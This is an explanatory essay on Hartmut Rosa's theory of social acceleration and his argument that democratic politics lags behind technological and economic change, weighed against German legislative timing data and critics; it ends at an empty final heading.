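# Hartmut Rosa on Why Democratic Politics Falls Behind Technological Change

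## Hartmut Rosa and his theory of social acceleration

Hartmut Rosa is a German sociologist best known for his theory of social acceleration. He argues that technology, social institutions and everyday life have been speeding up since the eighteenth century, and that modern societies depend too heavily on this acceleration to simply stop. Democratic decisions need time, he concludes, but they get less and less of it as technology and the economy speed up. As a result, parts of society that depend on each other no longer move at the same pace, which Rosa calls desynchronization.

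Rosa was born in 1965 and completed his doctorate in Berlin in 1997 under the political scientist Herfried Münkler and the philosopher Axel Honneth. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he has been professor of sociology in Jena since 2005 and has directed the Max-Weber-Kolleg, an institute for advanced study at the University of Erfurt, since 2013. He works in the tradition of critical theory, which Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and their circle founded in Frankfurt between the wars. He told two Italian philosophers in *Tuning Back to the World* (2026) that this tradition is distinctive because it treats alienation, a disturbed relation between people and their world, as a product of society rather than part of the human condition.

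Rosa's dissertation on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor came out in 1998. He made his name with *Beschleunigung* (2005), published in English in 2013 as *Social Acceleration: A New Theory of Modernity*. He then edited the collection *High-Speed Society* (2009) with the political scientist William Scheuerman, and wrote *Alienation and Acceleration* (2010) and *Resonanz* (2016), in which he looks for the opposite of alienation. Montero and Torres (2020), in *Acceleration, Alienation, and Resonance*, divide this work at about 2009. Before then, Rosa mostly analyses how social systems function and fall out of step; afterwards he asks what a good life would be. His argument about democracy began in the earlier period.

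### Three forms of acceleration

In *What is Social Acceleration?*, the second chapter of the 2013 book, Rosa defines acceleration as "an increase in quantity per unit of time". The quantity may be kilometres travelled or goods produced, but also jobs held in a working life or things done in a day. Rosa replaces distance in the school physics formula with quantity of any kind because people also speak of acceleration when processors get faster, when marriages get shorter and when they eat lunch in a hurry. The formula covers few such cases, since someone who moves house more often does not travel any distance faster. Rosa concedes that his broad definition does not establish a causal link between the things it covers. He sorts them into three forms and treats the connection between these forms as a question for research.

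Technological acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of goal-directed processes, chiefly transport, communication and production. In the eighteenth century the journey from Europe to America took several weeks; by plane it takes about six hours. Rosa also includes faster administration and decision-making when an organization achieves them through new techniques.

The acceleration of social change means that institutions, habits and relationships change at an increasing rate. A factory that reorganizes its work once has changed, but Rosa speaks of acceleration only when such reorganizations come at ever shorter intervals. This can happen without anyone intending it. He describes technological acceleration as happening within society, and faster social change as an acceleration of society itself.

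The pace of life rises when people fit more actions or experiences into a day, a year or a lifetime. They can act faster, cut out pauses, or do several things at once, such as cooking while watching television and talking on the phone. The pace of life also has a subjective side, the feeling of being short of time and unable to keep up.

### Why faster technology does not by itself make life faster

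Rosa argues that, as a matter of logic, faster machines should give people more free time. If nobody washed more clothes, drove further or wrote more messages than before, the machines would save hours and life would become calmer. If people still feel hurried, the cause must be how much they do. Popular writers who blame stress on fast technology have missed this point.

If the amount to be done grows by a factor *g* and the speed of doing it by a factor *a*, the time needed changes by the factor *g/a*. People gain free time if *g* is smaller than *a*, need the same amount of time if the two are equal, and run short of time if *g* is larger. In the book, Rosa gives the example of a journey whose distance triples while speed doubles, so it takes one and a half times as long. In *Aceleración social* (2011), the Spanish version of an article from 2003, the distance quadruples while speed doubles,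 so the journey takes twice as long.

Rosa gave a fuller illustration, with invented numbers, in an interview with the organization Ouishare. He imagines writing ten letters a day fifty years ago, which takes him two hours, or twelve minutes each. E-mail doubles his speed, so ten messages take one hour and he gains an hour. If he writes twenty messages, he is back to two hours, and thirty take three. To write thirty in two hours, he must finish each in four minutes, although e-mail alone only cut the time to six.

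The example of the twenty messages reveals some looseness in the theory. Rosa defines the pace of life as the number of actions per unit of time, and that number has doubled, from ten letters in two hours to twenty e-mails. Yet he also holds that the pace of life does not change when growth and speed rise together. In the example, time pressure stays the same, not the pace of life as he defines it. His definition and his claim are consistent only if the whole session at the desk counts as a single action, and Rosa does warn that deciding where an action begins and ends takes care.

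Time-use research offers stronger evidence that people use up the time they save than that life gets faster. Rosa cites a 1975 survey of 2,406 Americans. Each day, owners of dishwashers spent one minute more at home than people without them, owners of washing machines four minutes more, and owners of vacuum cleaners one minute less. Larger families may simply own more machines and have more washing, so the comparison does not show how the machines themselves affected people's time. Car owners travel further and more often in about the same time as people without cars. The American time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey concluded that gains and losses roughly cancel out, which by Rosa's formula would leave the pace of life unchanged. He replies that the same number of hours can hold more activity, as when someone vacuums while dinner cooks, and that new devices such as the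 video recorder bring new things to do. Both replies are plausible, but he admits that time-use studies can hardly measure either effect.

In the 2003 article, Rosa argues that people do more because of a self-reinforcing circle. New technology changes how people work and deal with one another; the internet, for example, created new occupations and new forms of contact. Because the world keeps changing, everyone stands on a "slippery slope", where anyone who rests for long falls behind in knowledge, equipment and even vocabulary. People therefore pack more into their days, run short of time, and turn to faster technology for relief. Rosa adds three forces that drive the circle from outside. Under capitalism, saving time earns money. Modern society has split into specialized fields such as law, science and the economy, each with its own dynamic. And people who no longer count on an eternal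 life hope to fit as much as they can into this one.

### The contraction of the present

Social change is much harder to measure than the speed of a train. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely four to reach 50 million connections. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen takes such figures as proof that social change is accelerating, but Rosa does not, because sociologists have never agreed on what counts as a social change. The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen types.

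Rosa measures the acceleration of social change by what the philosopher Hermann Lübbe calls the "contraction of the present" (*Gegenwartsschrumpfung*). For Lübbe, the past is whatever no longer holds, the future is whatever does not yet hold, and the present is the time in between, when people can still rely on what they have learned. A father's advice on how to find work belongs to the present as long as the labour market he knew still exists. When experience goes out of date sooner, the present becomes shorter. It may also shrink faster in one field, such as business, than in another, such as family life.

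Rosa (2011), in *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, uses families and jobs to trace how social change has sped up relative to the succession of generations. In early modern and older societies, change was slower than that succession. Farming households kept their structure for centuries, and sons took over their fathers' trades. In what Rosa calls classical modernity, the pace of change matched the succession of generations. Each couple founded its own family, which dissolved with their deaths, and young people chose their own occupation, but usually only once. In late modernity, change is faster than the succession of generations, and marriages and jobs follow one another within a single life. Rosa quotes the sociologist Richard Sennett as saying that the average university-educated American changes jobs eleven times in forty years of work.

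Generations matter because at most three or four are alive at once and can share their memories, which span eighty to a hundred years. People hardly experience changes slower than that. Once grandparents expect their grandchildren to live in a different world from their own, people begin to feel that history is moving somewhere. Following the historian Reinhart Koselleck, Rosa places this shift in Europe between about 1750 and 1830. Parties could then call themselves progressive or conservative, because history seemed to have a direction and they could push it forward or resist. In late modernity a great deal happens but no longer seems to lead anywhere, and politics becomes situational, with politicians taking up each problem as it becomes urgent.

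The boundary between the two periods is not sharp. Many sociologists date the start of late modernity to about the 1970s, while Rosa thinks the new experience of time became dominant only after 1989, with the end of the Cold War and the arrival of the internet. He calls the scheme simplified and intends it as a set of ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately exaggerated models that researchers can compare with the evidence. Divorce and job changes fit the model reasonably well, but they are only two indicators, and the sociologist Filip Vostal (2021), in *Social Acceleration*, finds some of the arguments in this debate "inflationary".

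### Dynamic stabilization

Many people complain about the pace, yet society does not slow down. Rosa explains this with what he calls dynamic stabilization. He defines a society as modern when it needs growth, acceleration and innovation merely to keep its institutions as they are. In *Acceleration theory, temporal regimes, and politics today* (2021), an interview with the sociologist Felipe Torres, he says that when growth stalls, companies close and people lose their jobs. Health care, schools, pensions and cultural institutions then get into difficulties, and eventually the political system loses its legitimacy.

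For this reason he calls acceleration a "structural requirement" rather than a "normative demand", which is something people want or believe they ought to want. He grants that many people dream of a slow life and that many oppose growth as a political goal. Their wishes make little difference while jobs and pensions depend on next year's growth, because they have to keep up the same pace as people who welcome acceleration just to maintain their position.

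Torres objected that India or Latin America might have their own kinds of acceleration. Rosa agreed that habits and expectations of time differ a good deal between countries, but insisted that all these societies depend on growth in the same way. This is partly true by definition, since he would not call a society modern if it could do without growth. His empirical claim is that China, Brazil, South Africa and the others need growth to keep their institutions going. In the interview he supports this with general observations, such as rising rates of burnout, rather than measurements.

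Rosa is equally firm that nothing slows modern society down as strongly as other forces speed it up. Traffic jams are a by-product of speed, and the slow-food movement is a reaction to it. Managers who take up meditation often do so to work faster afterwards. The pandemic was the main exception, because governments grounded most air traffic and closed schools. Rosa told Torres that a modern society can of course be slowed down, but only by driving its institutions into crisis, and that the lockdowns had left the need for growth untouched. The lockdowns are a weak test of his theory because they shut firms and schools directly, which would have harmed them whether or not they depended on growth.

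Rosa objects to a society that must speed up every year without making progress, but he does not recommend slowness for its own sake. He says that a fast ambulance is better than a slow one, and that farms should produce more where people go hungry.

### Deliberative democracy

How much this matters for politics depends on what one expects of it, and Rosa expects a lot. In the 2026 interview, he says democracy promises that citizens can shape the structures of their common life "together, on equal terms". The German word for this shaping is *Gestaltung*. A political community has shaping power when it sets the direction of social change by its own decisions.

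Rosa leans towards a republican view of democracy, in which citizens listen to one another and let themselves be changed by what they hear. That brings him close to the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that laws are legitimate when they result from public argument among those affected or their representatives. On this view, a majority can legitimately pass a law only if its members had to give reasons and hear objections before they voted.

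The best-known version of the theory comes from Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of critical theory's second generation, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Habermas describes lawmaking as having two tracks. The informal track is the public sphere, where citizens, associations, protest movements and the media argue with no fixed agenda or deadline. They can't pass laws there, but they can notice a problem, put it into words, and press it until those in office have to respond. The formal track runs through parliament, where elected representatives debate these concerns under rules of procedure and end the debate with a vote that binds everyone. Habermas wants the two tracks to stay connected, so that members of parliament decide on grounds that the wider public has had the chance to examine and dispute.

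## Why Rosa thinks democratic politics is too slow

Both of Habermas's tracks take time. Modern democracies no longer have this time, Rosa argued in the 2003 article, whose title speaks of a "desynchronized high-speed society". He returned to the subject in 2005, in *The Speed of Global Flows and the Pace of Democratic Politics*. The argument has six steps:

1. Democracy promises citizens that they can shape their society by their own decisions.
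2. To do that, they have to organize their interests, argue, reach a decision and carry it out. All of this takes time, and they can shorten it only a little.
3. Technology, science and markets have no comparable speed limit and keep accelerating.
4. Politicians therefore have less and less time for each decision.
5. Meanwhile, they need more time than before to decide well.
6. As a result, their decisions come too late, soon need replacing, or pass to faster bodies such as courts and markets, and citizens lose their shaping power.

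The argument works even if parliaments are no slower than they were in 1970, because they fall behind if they stay the same while everything they regulate speeds up. But it depends on the claim that democratic procedures can hardly go faster. Rosa argues that a society with many different groups inevitably takes time to deliberate and to combine their interests. Rosa and his Jena colleague Henning Laux add in *Die beschleunigte Demokratie*, an article on the financial crisis, that parliamentary procedures have kept almost the same tempo for decades (Laux and Rosa 2009). They suspect a quasi-natural speed limit, though this steady tempo does not prove that parliaments cannot speed up.

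Politicians could also close the gap by slowing technology and markets down, but Rosa thinks this would do too much damage. In his view, they would have to override the independence of science and the economy, which would practically end the division of modern society into specialized fields. This seems exaggerated, because drug regulators make companies wait years for approval and pharmaceutical research has survived as a field of its own.

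### Less time, and more to consider

Rosa gives three reasons why politicians have less and less time for each decision. First, science and the economy keep changing while politicians deliberate. By the time a parliament passes a law on stem-cell research or cloning after years of negotiation, new techniques may have made it obsolete. Second, more matters, of more kinds, need regulation, so each gets a smaller share of the agenda. Third, because conditions change quickly, fewer laws work for long, and the same problems keep coming back.

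The stem-cell example comes from the Swiss campaign for an "acceleration initiative", whose supporters used it to argue for shorter democratic procedures. Voters rejected the initiative in a referendum in March 2000.

Rosa also gives three reasons why good decisions now need more time. First, people share fewer traditions and convictions, so they take longer to agree, and it is often unclear beforehand which groups need to be included. Second, the future is harder to predict. Anyone designing a pension system, for example, has to guess how long people will live and work, what share of them will have jobs, and whether the nation-state will still be in charge of pensions. Third, decisions about nuclear power or genetic engineering have consequences that last far into the future and may be irreversible, so they need more thought.

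A hypothetical parliament shows how the two trends combine. If it sits for 600 hours a year and passes 100 laws, it has six hours for each. If it has to pass 150, it has four. If a careful decision also now takes eight hours instead of six, members have half the time they need, even though they work no more slowly than before.

Laux and Rosa see this pattern in the German parliament, the Bundestag, whose members pass more laws than ever in roughly the same sitting time. In a 2007 survey by researchers in Jena, 90 percent of members said they had too little time to think about the problems before them, though a single survey cannot show that earlier members felt less rushed.

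When parliament is too slow, Rosa says, decisions pass to the courts, to the market and to individuals, who have to settle privately the moral questions that the community no longer settles together. He also cites William Scheuerman, his co-editor on *High-Speed Society*, who observes that power has long been shifting from legislatures to governments for the sake of speed. These decisions involve less public argument beforehand, which is itself a loss on Rosa's view of democracy.

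### Situational politics

Rosa understands situational politics by analogy with what he calls situational identity. In classical modernity, people could treat their life as a project with a direction. People with a situational identity have given up such plans and respond to whatever comes up. They are constantly on the move but no longer feel that they are getting anywhere, which Rosa regards as a form of inertia.

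Politics becomes situational when politicians react to pressures as they arise and no longer pursue a vision of their own. Their decisions are then mostly defensive attempts to delay changes that others have started. A political project, by contrast, is a long-term plan to shape society. A government that builds a welfare state over twenty years has a project and can judge each law by whether it brings the goal closer. A government that puts together a rescue package whenever a bank fails may be just as busy, but its politics are situational.

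Nation-states once sped up trade and travel by standardizing time, language and law. Max Weber considered bureaucracy the fastest and most efficient form of administration, and representative democracy allowed states to adapt more quickly to new social needs. Rosa argues that the same institutions now hold up the acceleration they helped to start. Borders obstruct global exchange, officials delay investments, and parliaments take too long over urgent decisions. In Laux and Rosa's words, politics has turned from a pacemaker into a brake. An institution can become a brake without slowing down itself, if the society around it speeds up.

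As evidence, Rosa points to the neoliberal demand for deregulation, which he reads as a reaction to slow bureaucracies. He also suggests that the state's slowness may have helped bring down the Soviet empire. If so, slowness is a weakness of large states in general, and democratic deliberation cannot be its only cause.

Rosa also thinks that progressives and conservatives have switched sides on the speed of change. Progressives once wanted to speed it up, but now they tend to defend things that slow it down, such as local ties, environmental protection and political control of the economy. Conservatives now call for new technology, fast markets and quick administrative decisions. This description fits some disputes better than others, since an environmentalist who wants to restrict air traffic, for example, probably also wants parliament to pass the restrictions soon.

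### The financial crisis of 2008

Laux and Rosa use the financial crisis to ask whether governments can still make rational decisions. They call a political decision rational if those responsible carefully examined the alternatives beforehand and the result is reasonably satisfactory by the community's own standards. A decision may meet only 60 percent of these requirements and still count as rational, as long as the outcome is better than if the government had done nothing.

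On 10 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers announced that it had failed to raise the capital it needed to survive and expected a quarterly loss of 3.9 billion dollars. The US government had five days to decide whether to save a bank with 28,000 employees, and nobody knew exactly how many other firms depended on it, or how heavily. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met the heads of the other large banks, but they found no solution. The government let Lehman fail, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The world's financial system went into crisis, and officials later admitted that the decision had been a mistake.

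Laux and Rosa contrast these five days with the 225 days that the Bundestag takes on average to pass a law that needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. But the two figures measure different things. Paulson did not have to wait for a parliamentary debate, and a dictator would have had the same five days. The Lehman case is better evidence of how little time markets can leave any government than of how slow democracy is.

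Germany's second stimulus package, worth about 50 billion euros, is a better test because parliament had to approve it. The governing parties agreed to it on 12 January 2009. The cabinet approved it on 27 January, the Bundestag on 13 February and the Bundesrat on 20 February. To move this quickly, members suspended some of their own rules of procedure with the opposition's help. Almost all experts still complained that the package came far too late. According to Laux and Rosa, it took effect only on 1 July. They expected the money to reach the economy at the end of the year at the earliest, because the states first had to choose projects and invite bids.

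Parliament voted less than four weeks after the cabinet's decision, so most of the delay came after the vote. This weakens the claim that deliberation makes democracies late. Laux and Rosa would answer that parliament was fast because its members cut deliberation short. They say hurried procedures make decisions faster but no more rational.

They find the same trade-off in SoFFin, the fund that Germany set up in October 2008 to rescue its banks. It had a staff of 23, negotiated directly with the companies that wanted help, and decided within four weeks on 18.2 billion euros of aid for Commerzbank. It was not subject to the usual parliamentary control of the budget, and the government refused the Bundestag a say in the fund's spending, partly on the ground that the crisis called for quick decisions.

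Their explanation of why states had withdrawn from financial markets is more debatable. They concede that neoliberal ideology played a part, but argue that politicians also gave up regulation to avoid responsibility for decisions they could no longer make rationally. They offer no direct evidence of such motives and openly start from the "idealistic" assumption that politicians seek the common good. They are also inconsistent about how much more time would help. Without time pressure, they write, politicians could study the new financial products and decide on a firmer basis. But they also expect that nobody will be able to tell even afterwards whether the stimulus worked, in which case a few more months of study would not have helped much.

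The 2009 article is about disappointed expectations of politics and does not mention populism. *Desynchronisation und Populismus* (Bohmann, Laux and Rosa, 2018) makes that connection, returning to financial regulation as an example of a crisis of democracy. The earlier article already suggests how the two might be related. If governments keep promising control but act too late, voters may turn to someone who promises to bypass procedures. Reheis (2018) names Rosa among the authors whose work others use to explain right-wing populism by acceleration. However, an article in the development magazine D+C points out that right-wing populists rarely complain about acceleration and instead blame hostile global forces. Their voters might still be reacting to the pace of change without describing it that way, but this would need separate evidence.

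### Acting and executing

In *Situation und Konstellation*, Rosa (2026) offers a different explanation of why politicians, and people in general, feel powerless. He distinguishes between acting and executing. People act when they use their judgment and experience in a complex and often ambiguous situation. They execute when they apply rules or carry out what other people or an algorithm have already decided. Rosa believes that executing is replacing acting in more and more areas of life, so that people lose their room for manoeuvre.

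His best-known example is a football match between Freiburg and Wolfsburg towards the end of the 2022/23 season. Nils Petersen, a striker whom the Freiburg fans adored, came on for his farewell and scored twice, the second time with a header shortly before the end. The match was already decided, Wolfsburg had nothing left to play for, and nobody protested against the goal. Then the video assistant, who checks the footage in Cologne, reported slight contact between two players in midfield long before the goal. The contact counted as a foul, so the referee had to disallow the goal.

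For the referee on the pitch, the match was what Rosa calls a situation, a whole with blurred edges that included the score, the point in the season, the noise of the crowd and Petersen's history with the club. The video assistant dealt with a constellation, a set of clearly identifiable items in fixed, measurable and often yes-or-no relations, such as whether the Freiburg player touched his opponent's foot. Rosa takes both terms from the philosopher Hermann Schmitz. "Situation" here means a setting in which people can use their judgment, a much more favourable sense than in "situational politics", where it meant being at the mercy of events.

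Rosa writes that there are overwhelmingly good reasons for clear rules in public life. A referee moved by Petersen's farewell might be unfair to Wolfsburg, and officials who are free to judge each case can abuse that freedom. But he worries about what happens when rules leave no room for judgment.

In this context, Rosa argues that once a job consists only of executing, AI can do it better, faster and more reliably than a person. As a professor, he is supposed to grade essays by a checklist that covers whether the question is clear and the sources are adequate. An AI could do this perfectly well. But he has given top marks to essays that failed most of these criteria, because the student was on to something new.

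Rosa went further when Gergolet (2026), in *Lo spazio di manovra si è eroso*, interviewed him for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. He said that AI replaces action rather than making it easier. If he asks it for an obituary, it writes the obituary for him instead of helping him write better. The person is involved before and after the writing, but no longer during it. This claim is broader than the one about checklists, because writing an obituary calls for judgment. It also doesn't account for people who write their own text and use AI to improve it. Rosa is discussing what AI does to human judgment and agency, and does not argue here that AI develops too fast for lawmakers.

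He also applies the distinction to politics. Public debate reduces complicated problems to yes-or-no questions, such as whether to deliver cruise missiles, deport refugees or require heat pumps. He told Gergolet that politicians enter politics to shape the world but find that they can shape nothing, because economic constraints, national and international laws and interest groups paralyse them. Donald Trump and Elon Musk attract voters by promising to ignore such limits, and the Brexit campaign made the same promise with its slogan "Take back control". Rosa thinks populism answers a real longing to act, but he does not think Trump makes good use of room for manoeuvre, since Trump destroys the situation itself.

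*Book Review* (2026), in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, credits Rosa with criticizing populism, but its main objection is that the book gives no criterion for when judgment should override a rule. A politician could therefore use its argument to declare a state of emergency and claim to know what is right for the people. The reviewer also asks why the referee in Rosa's football example should have decided in favour of Freiburg, apparently Rosa's own team, and whether he should also have considered that it was the Wolfsburg goalkeeper's birthday. Much of the evidence is anecdotal or invented. Towards the end of the book, Rosa admits that people bend rules all the time and that social life would stop if they didn't, which makes the problem look smaller than he claims.

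Kilian Thomas of *Philosophie Magazin* was kinder, calling the book "a vibrant plea for a mature form of liberalism" in a quotation on the publisher Suhrkamp's page for *Situation and Constellation*. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, but Thomas has a point, because Rosa does defend equal treatment and protection against arbitrary power. That defense doesn't answer the objection about the missing criterion.

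The remedy depends on whether rules or speed are to blame. With another month, the US government could have found out which firms would suffer if Lehman failed. The referee in Freiburg would have had to disallow the goal even with an hour to think. More discretion would have helped him, but Paulson would still not have known what was in Lehman's books. The two explanations can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same institution. Someone worried about speed would see the German rescue fund as a warning, because 23 people decided what parliament should have debated. But those 23 people had the discretion that Rosa now wants to win back.

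## Critics and evidence on whether democracies fall behind

Rosa's claim that democratic procedures can hardly go faster is the easiest step in his argument to check, because parliaments record the dates of their readings and votes. The political scientists Karow and Bukow (2016) checked it for Germany in *Demokratie unter Zeitdruck?*, measuring how long 3,074 federal laws from the six legislative periods between 1990 and 2013 took from introduction in the Bundestag to publication. If lawmakers were responding to the acceleration Rosa describes, the process should have become shorter.

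The average time a law took fell from 224 days in 1994–98 to 157 days in 2009–13. Karow and Bukow also timed the stages separately. The table gives their averages in days and the number of new laws per day.

| Legislative period | Introduction to first reading | First reading to final vote | Final vote to publication | Whole process | Laws per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 23 | 107 | 81 | 210 | 0.34 |
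| 1994–98 | 26 | 110 | 88 | 224 | 0.38 |
| 1998–2002 | 21 | 68 | 83 | 173 | 0.37 |
| 2002–05 | 15 | 58 | 85 | 159 | 0.35 |
| 2005–09 | 20 | 73 | 70 | 163 | 0.41 |
| 2009–13 | 20 | 59 | 78 | 157 | 0.37 |

Of the 67 days saved between 1994–98 and 2009–13, 51 came from the stage between the first reading and the final vote, when committees examine the bill and members debate it. After the vote, the law passes to the Bundesrat, the government and the federal president. Karow and Bukow expected no speed-up at this stage, because short deadlines already apply, and they found none.

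These figures count against Rosa. Members nearly halved the time between first reading and vote. The legal deadlines did not prevent this, since most set a maximum time for a step, not a minimum. Laux and Rosa wrote in 2009 that parliamentary procedures had kept almost the same tempo for decades, but by then the Bundestag had been working faster for about ten years.

Rosa could also use the same figures in reply. The Bundestag saved time mainly in the stage where deliberation takes place, and Karow and Bukow did not measure whether debates got worse or whether the opposition could still check the government properly. Rosa could add that parliament can save these weeks only once. After the drop in 1998 the average fell only a little further, while technology, on his account, kept accelerating. The Bundestag may have been unable to go any faster, or its members may have seen no reason to.

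It is also unclear why the Bundestag sped up. Karow and Bukow interpret the change as a response to outside pressure, but pressure that builds over decades should shorten procedures gradually, and the drop was sudden. In 1998 Gerhard Schröder's coalition replaced Helmut Kohl's, and a year later the Bundestag moved from Bonn to Berlin. Either event could have changed how members organized their work, and Karow and Bukow leave the explanation to later research.

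Some of their other expectations proved wrong. They thought the governing parties would introduce more bills from within parliament, because a bill from the cabinet has to go to the Bundesrat first. The share of laws that began in parliament rose from 13 to 18 percent under Schröder but then fell to 11. They also considered whether the Bundestag might resist the pressure by debating some laws for an unusually long time. But the share of laws that took at least twice the average time stayed at about a tenth and was lowest in the last period, at 8 percent.

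The number of laws also did not grow steadily, which weakens Rosa's claim that each matter gets a smaller share of the agenda. Laux and Rosa were right when they wrote that members were passing more laws than ever, because the 609 laws of 2005–09 were a record. But the number fell to 536 in the next period, about the same daily rate as in 1949–53, when the first Bundestag passed 545. Rosa could answer that laws have become longer and more complicated, which Karow and Bukow did not measure.

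Party conflict also slows laws down. When the opposition controls the Bundesrat, laws take 27 days longer on average, which Karow and Bukow call a moderate effect. But opposition majorities tend to arise late in a legislative period, when bills move faster anyway. After a statistical model accounts for this timing, the estimated delay rises to 72 days, more than the time the Bundestag saved after 1998. The model explains only 8 percent of the variation between laws, but some of the slowness Rosa attributes to deliberation may come from two chambers blocking each other.

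A bill may spend weeks just waiting, so the time it takes to pass is a poor guide to how much work legislators put into it. In *The Metronome of Legislation*, Jasmin Riedl instead measures pace, by analogy with beats per minute in music. She lists every procedural step for each law adopted between autumn 1990 and autumn 2013. Put simply, if two bills both take 100 days but one goes through twelve steps and the other four, the first has three times the pace. She finds that the government and its parties are rarely able or willing to speed up the process.

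This seems to contradict Karow and Bukow, who studied the same years. Both can be right if the Bundestag came to handle bills faster overall while governments seldom pushed a particular bill ahead of the rest. Riedl's data could also help settle whether deliberation suffered. If laws now take fewer days but go through as many hearings and committee meetings as before, members have cut waiting time rather than debate.

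Neither measurement shows whether laws came too late. Karow and Bukow measure the time from a bill's arrival in the Bundestag to its publication. A law that passes in 157 days can still be years late if ministries were slow to draft it or nobody noticed the problem in time. Most of the delay in the German stimulus package of 2009 came after parliament had voted.

### Drawing on earlier debates

Rosa gives nuclear power as one example of a decision that now needs more time. In *Infinite Acceleration?*, Andreas Schäfer argues that even such decisions can be quick. Germany decided very quickly to phase out nuclear power, and he considers the decision still legitimate because Germans had argued about the subject for decades. Politicians could draw on the positions, technical scenarios and arguments from these disputes. Schäfer calls the media and other institutions that preserve such material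 the "democratic archive". He argues that Rosa overlooks this archive because Rosa assumes that democratic processes need a fixed amount of time and ignores the history of a conflict.

The conflict over the 2011 euro rescue package, by contrast, was fairly new, so the archive was almost empty, and politicians sacrificed legitimacy to act faster. Schäfer accepts Rosa's diagnosis in this case.

The archive lets people deliberate in advance more than it shortens deliberation. That helps least with new technologies and financial products, where Rosa's argument is strongest. Rosa could also object that old arguments go out of date sooner as the present contracts. But new subjects often raise questions that people have long debated. A dispute about a new medical technique, for example, may depend on questions of consent and acceptable risk.

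### What governments can choose

Rosa attributes the mismatch in speed to social structures that politicians can hardly influence. The political theorist Michael Saward (2015) objects in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* that speed does not determine whether a state can control something. Governments may be able to regulate fast investment decisions by companies on their own territory, yet they struggle with slow developments such as ageing populations and global warming. Refugees travelling to Australia by boat did not move quickly, but successive Australian governments still found it hard to decide what to do. Saward concludes that a state's ability to keep control "all depends" on the case.

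His examples prove that speed is not the only reason governments fail. Rosa can accept that, because he needs only the weaker claim that a fast process is harder to regulate than an otherwise similar slow one. Global warming doesn't test this claim, since governments would have to act together to stop it however fast it happened.

Saward is more persuasive when he argues that politicians can use time for their own purposes. A mayor may publicly promise immediate action while privately consulting widely. Garwe, Engst and colleagues (2022) argue in *Temporal Strategies* that governments also choose when to hurry, speeding up or delaying bills when the majority in the second chamber may be about to change. Markus Müller writes in *Il faut donner du temps au temps*, an essay on lawmaking, that time pressure is often self-imposed and that giving in to it is usually a mistake. Rosa could reply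 that a government that rushes a bill through before it loses its majority is practising situational politics. That may be so, but such a government is reacting to the electoral calendar, not to technology or markets.

In *Vers une pétrification du politique ?*, his review of the French translation of *Beschleunigung*, Édouard Gardella complains that Rosa's focus on structures obscures the people who cause acceleration or resist it. Rosa himself writes early in the book that conflicts over who sets the tempo are central to power. Yet he ends with four possible futures, and he thinks the most likely is a race into the abyss that only catastrophes can stop. Gardella would like a fifth, in which people fight for control over time and sometimes win.

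The philosopher Bart Zantvoort raises a related difficulty. Rosa argues that politics is too inert to direct change in the "frenetic standstill" of late modernity, yet he recommends bringing the economy under social control and introducing a basic income. Zantvoort doubts that a paralysed political system could do so. If it could, politics would have more power to direct change than Rosa's argument allows.

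Saward proposes redesigning democracy. He thinks Rosa and others take one familiar model for granted, with national elections and a central parliament, although people can organize democracy in many ways. To protect time for debate, he proposes measures such as compulsory pauses for public comment, referendums in several stages, and citizens' juries. He would also move decisions to towns, or to schools, cooperatives and other associations. Constitutions could protect people from economic pressure, for instance through a right to a guaranteed minimum income.

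Compulsory pauses might improve decisions, but they would delay them and widen the gap that worries Rosa. Moving decisions out of parliament is more promising, because many councils can deliberate at the same time, leaving parliament with less to decide, although a town council cannot regulate a world market. Saward grants that design is only one part of building a democracy, and he does not think the warnings about acceleration are entirely wrong.

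### When a difference in speed does harm

Rosa's view of society as split into specialized fields draws on the systems theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In such a society, it is normal for fields to move at different speeds. A court may need two years to settle a dispute over a contract that two traders concluded in seconds. Trade continues anyway, and traders can act quickly partly because contract law changes slowly. The political theorist William Connolly, whom Saward cites, even thinks differences in pace can be good for democracy. Näsström (2025), in *Is Democracy Fast or Slow?*, calls democracy a political order that "hurries slowly".

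Rosa can answer that he objects to a difference in speed only where one part of society depends on another and the slower part no longer does its job. Traders can wait for a judgment, but a law on cloning is of little use if the techniques it covers are already obsolete. The distinction is fair, but applying it requires knowing how much delay is too much, and Rosa offers examples rather than a threshold.

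### Populism and the demand for fast decisions

In his latest book, Rosa attributes populism to a longing to act. Casquete (2026), in *National Populism and Immediate Democracy*, instead applies the older theory of acceleration. He argues that right-wing populists succeed partly because they promise to make politics keep up with a faster society again. They offer quick, simple solutions, such as walls to stop immigration. Donald Trump, for example, promised to end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours.

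Casquete supports this with responses to a question in the European Values Study of 2017–18 about whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. In Germany, 39 percent of those who voted for the right-wing populist AfD thought it would be very or quite good, compared with 19 percent of voters overall. The corresponding figures were 40 and 24 percent for the National Front in France, 55 and 33 percent for the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands, and 33 and 25 percent for Fidesz in Hungary. But the question does not refer to speed, and people may want a strong leader because they distrust politicians or hope for tougher policies. Most AfD and National Front voters also rejected the idea. Casquete leaves open whether these parties create a demand for speed or respond to one.

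Populists in office can save time by governing by decree. Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy had broken records for decrees by 2023, despite its majority in parliament, and Trump signed 26 executive orders on the first day of his second term. Casquete acknowledges that other governments do the same. In Spain, the socialist Pedro Sánchez set the record for decrees between 2019 and 2023, largely because of the pandemic. This supports Rosa's claim that decisions pass to faster bodies but suggests that populism is not the main cause.

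Casquete also counts referendums as a shortcut, because parliaments usually debate at length before they vote. But in Switzerland, which the AfD and the Austrian Freedom Party take as their model, citizens can use a referendum to block a law at the end of the process, which adds a step. The Swiss rejected the acceleration initiative in a referendum.

### Measuring acceleration

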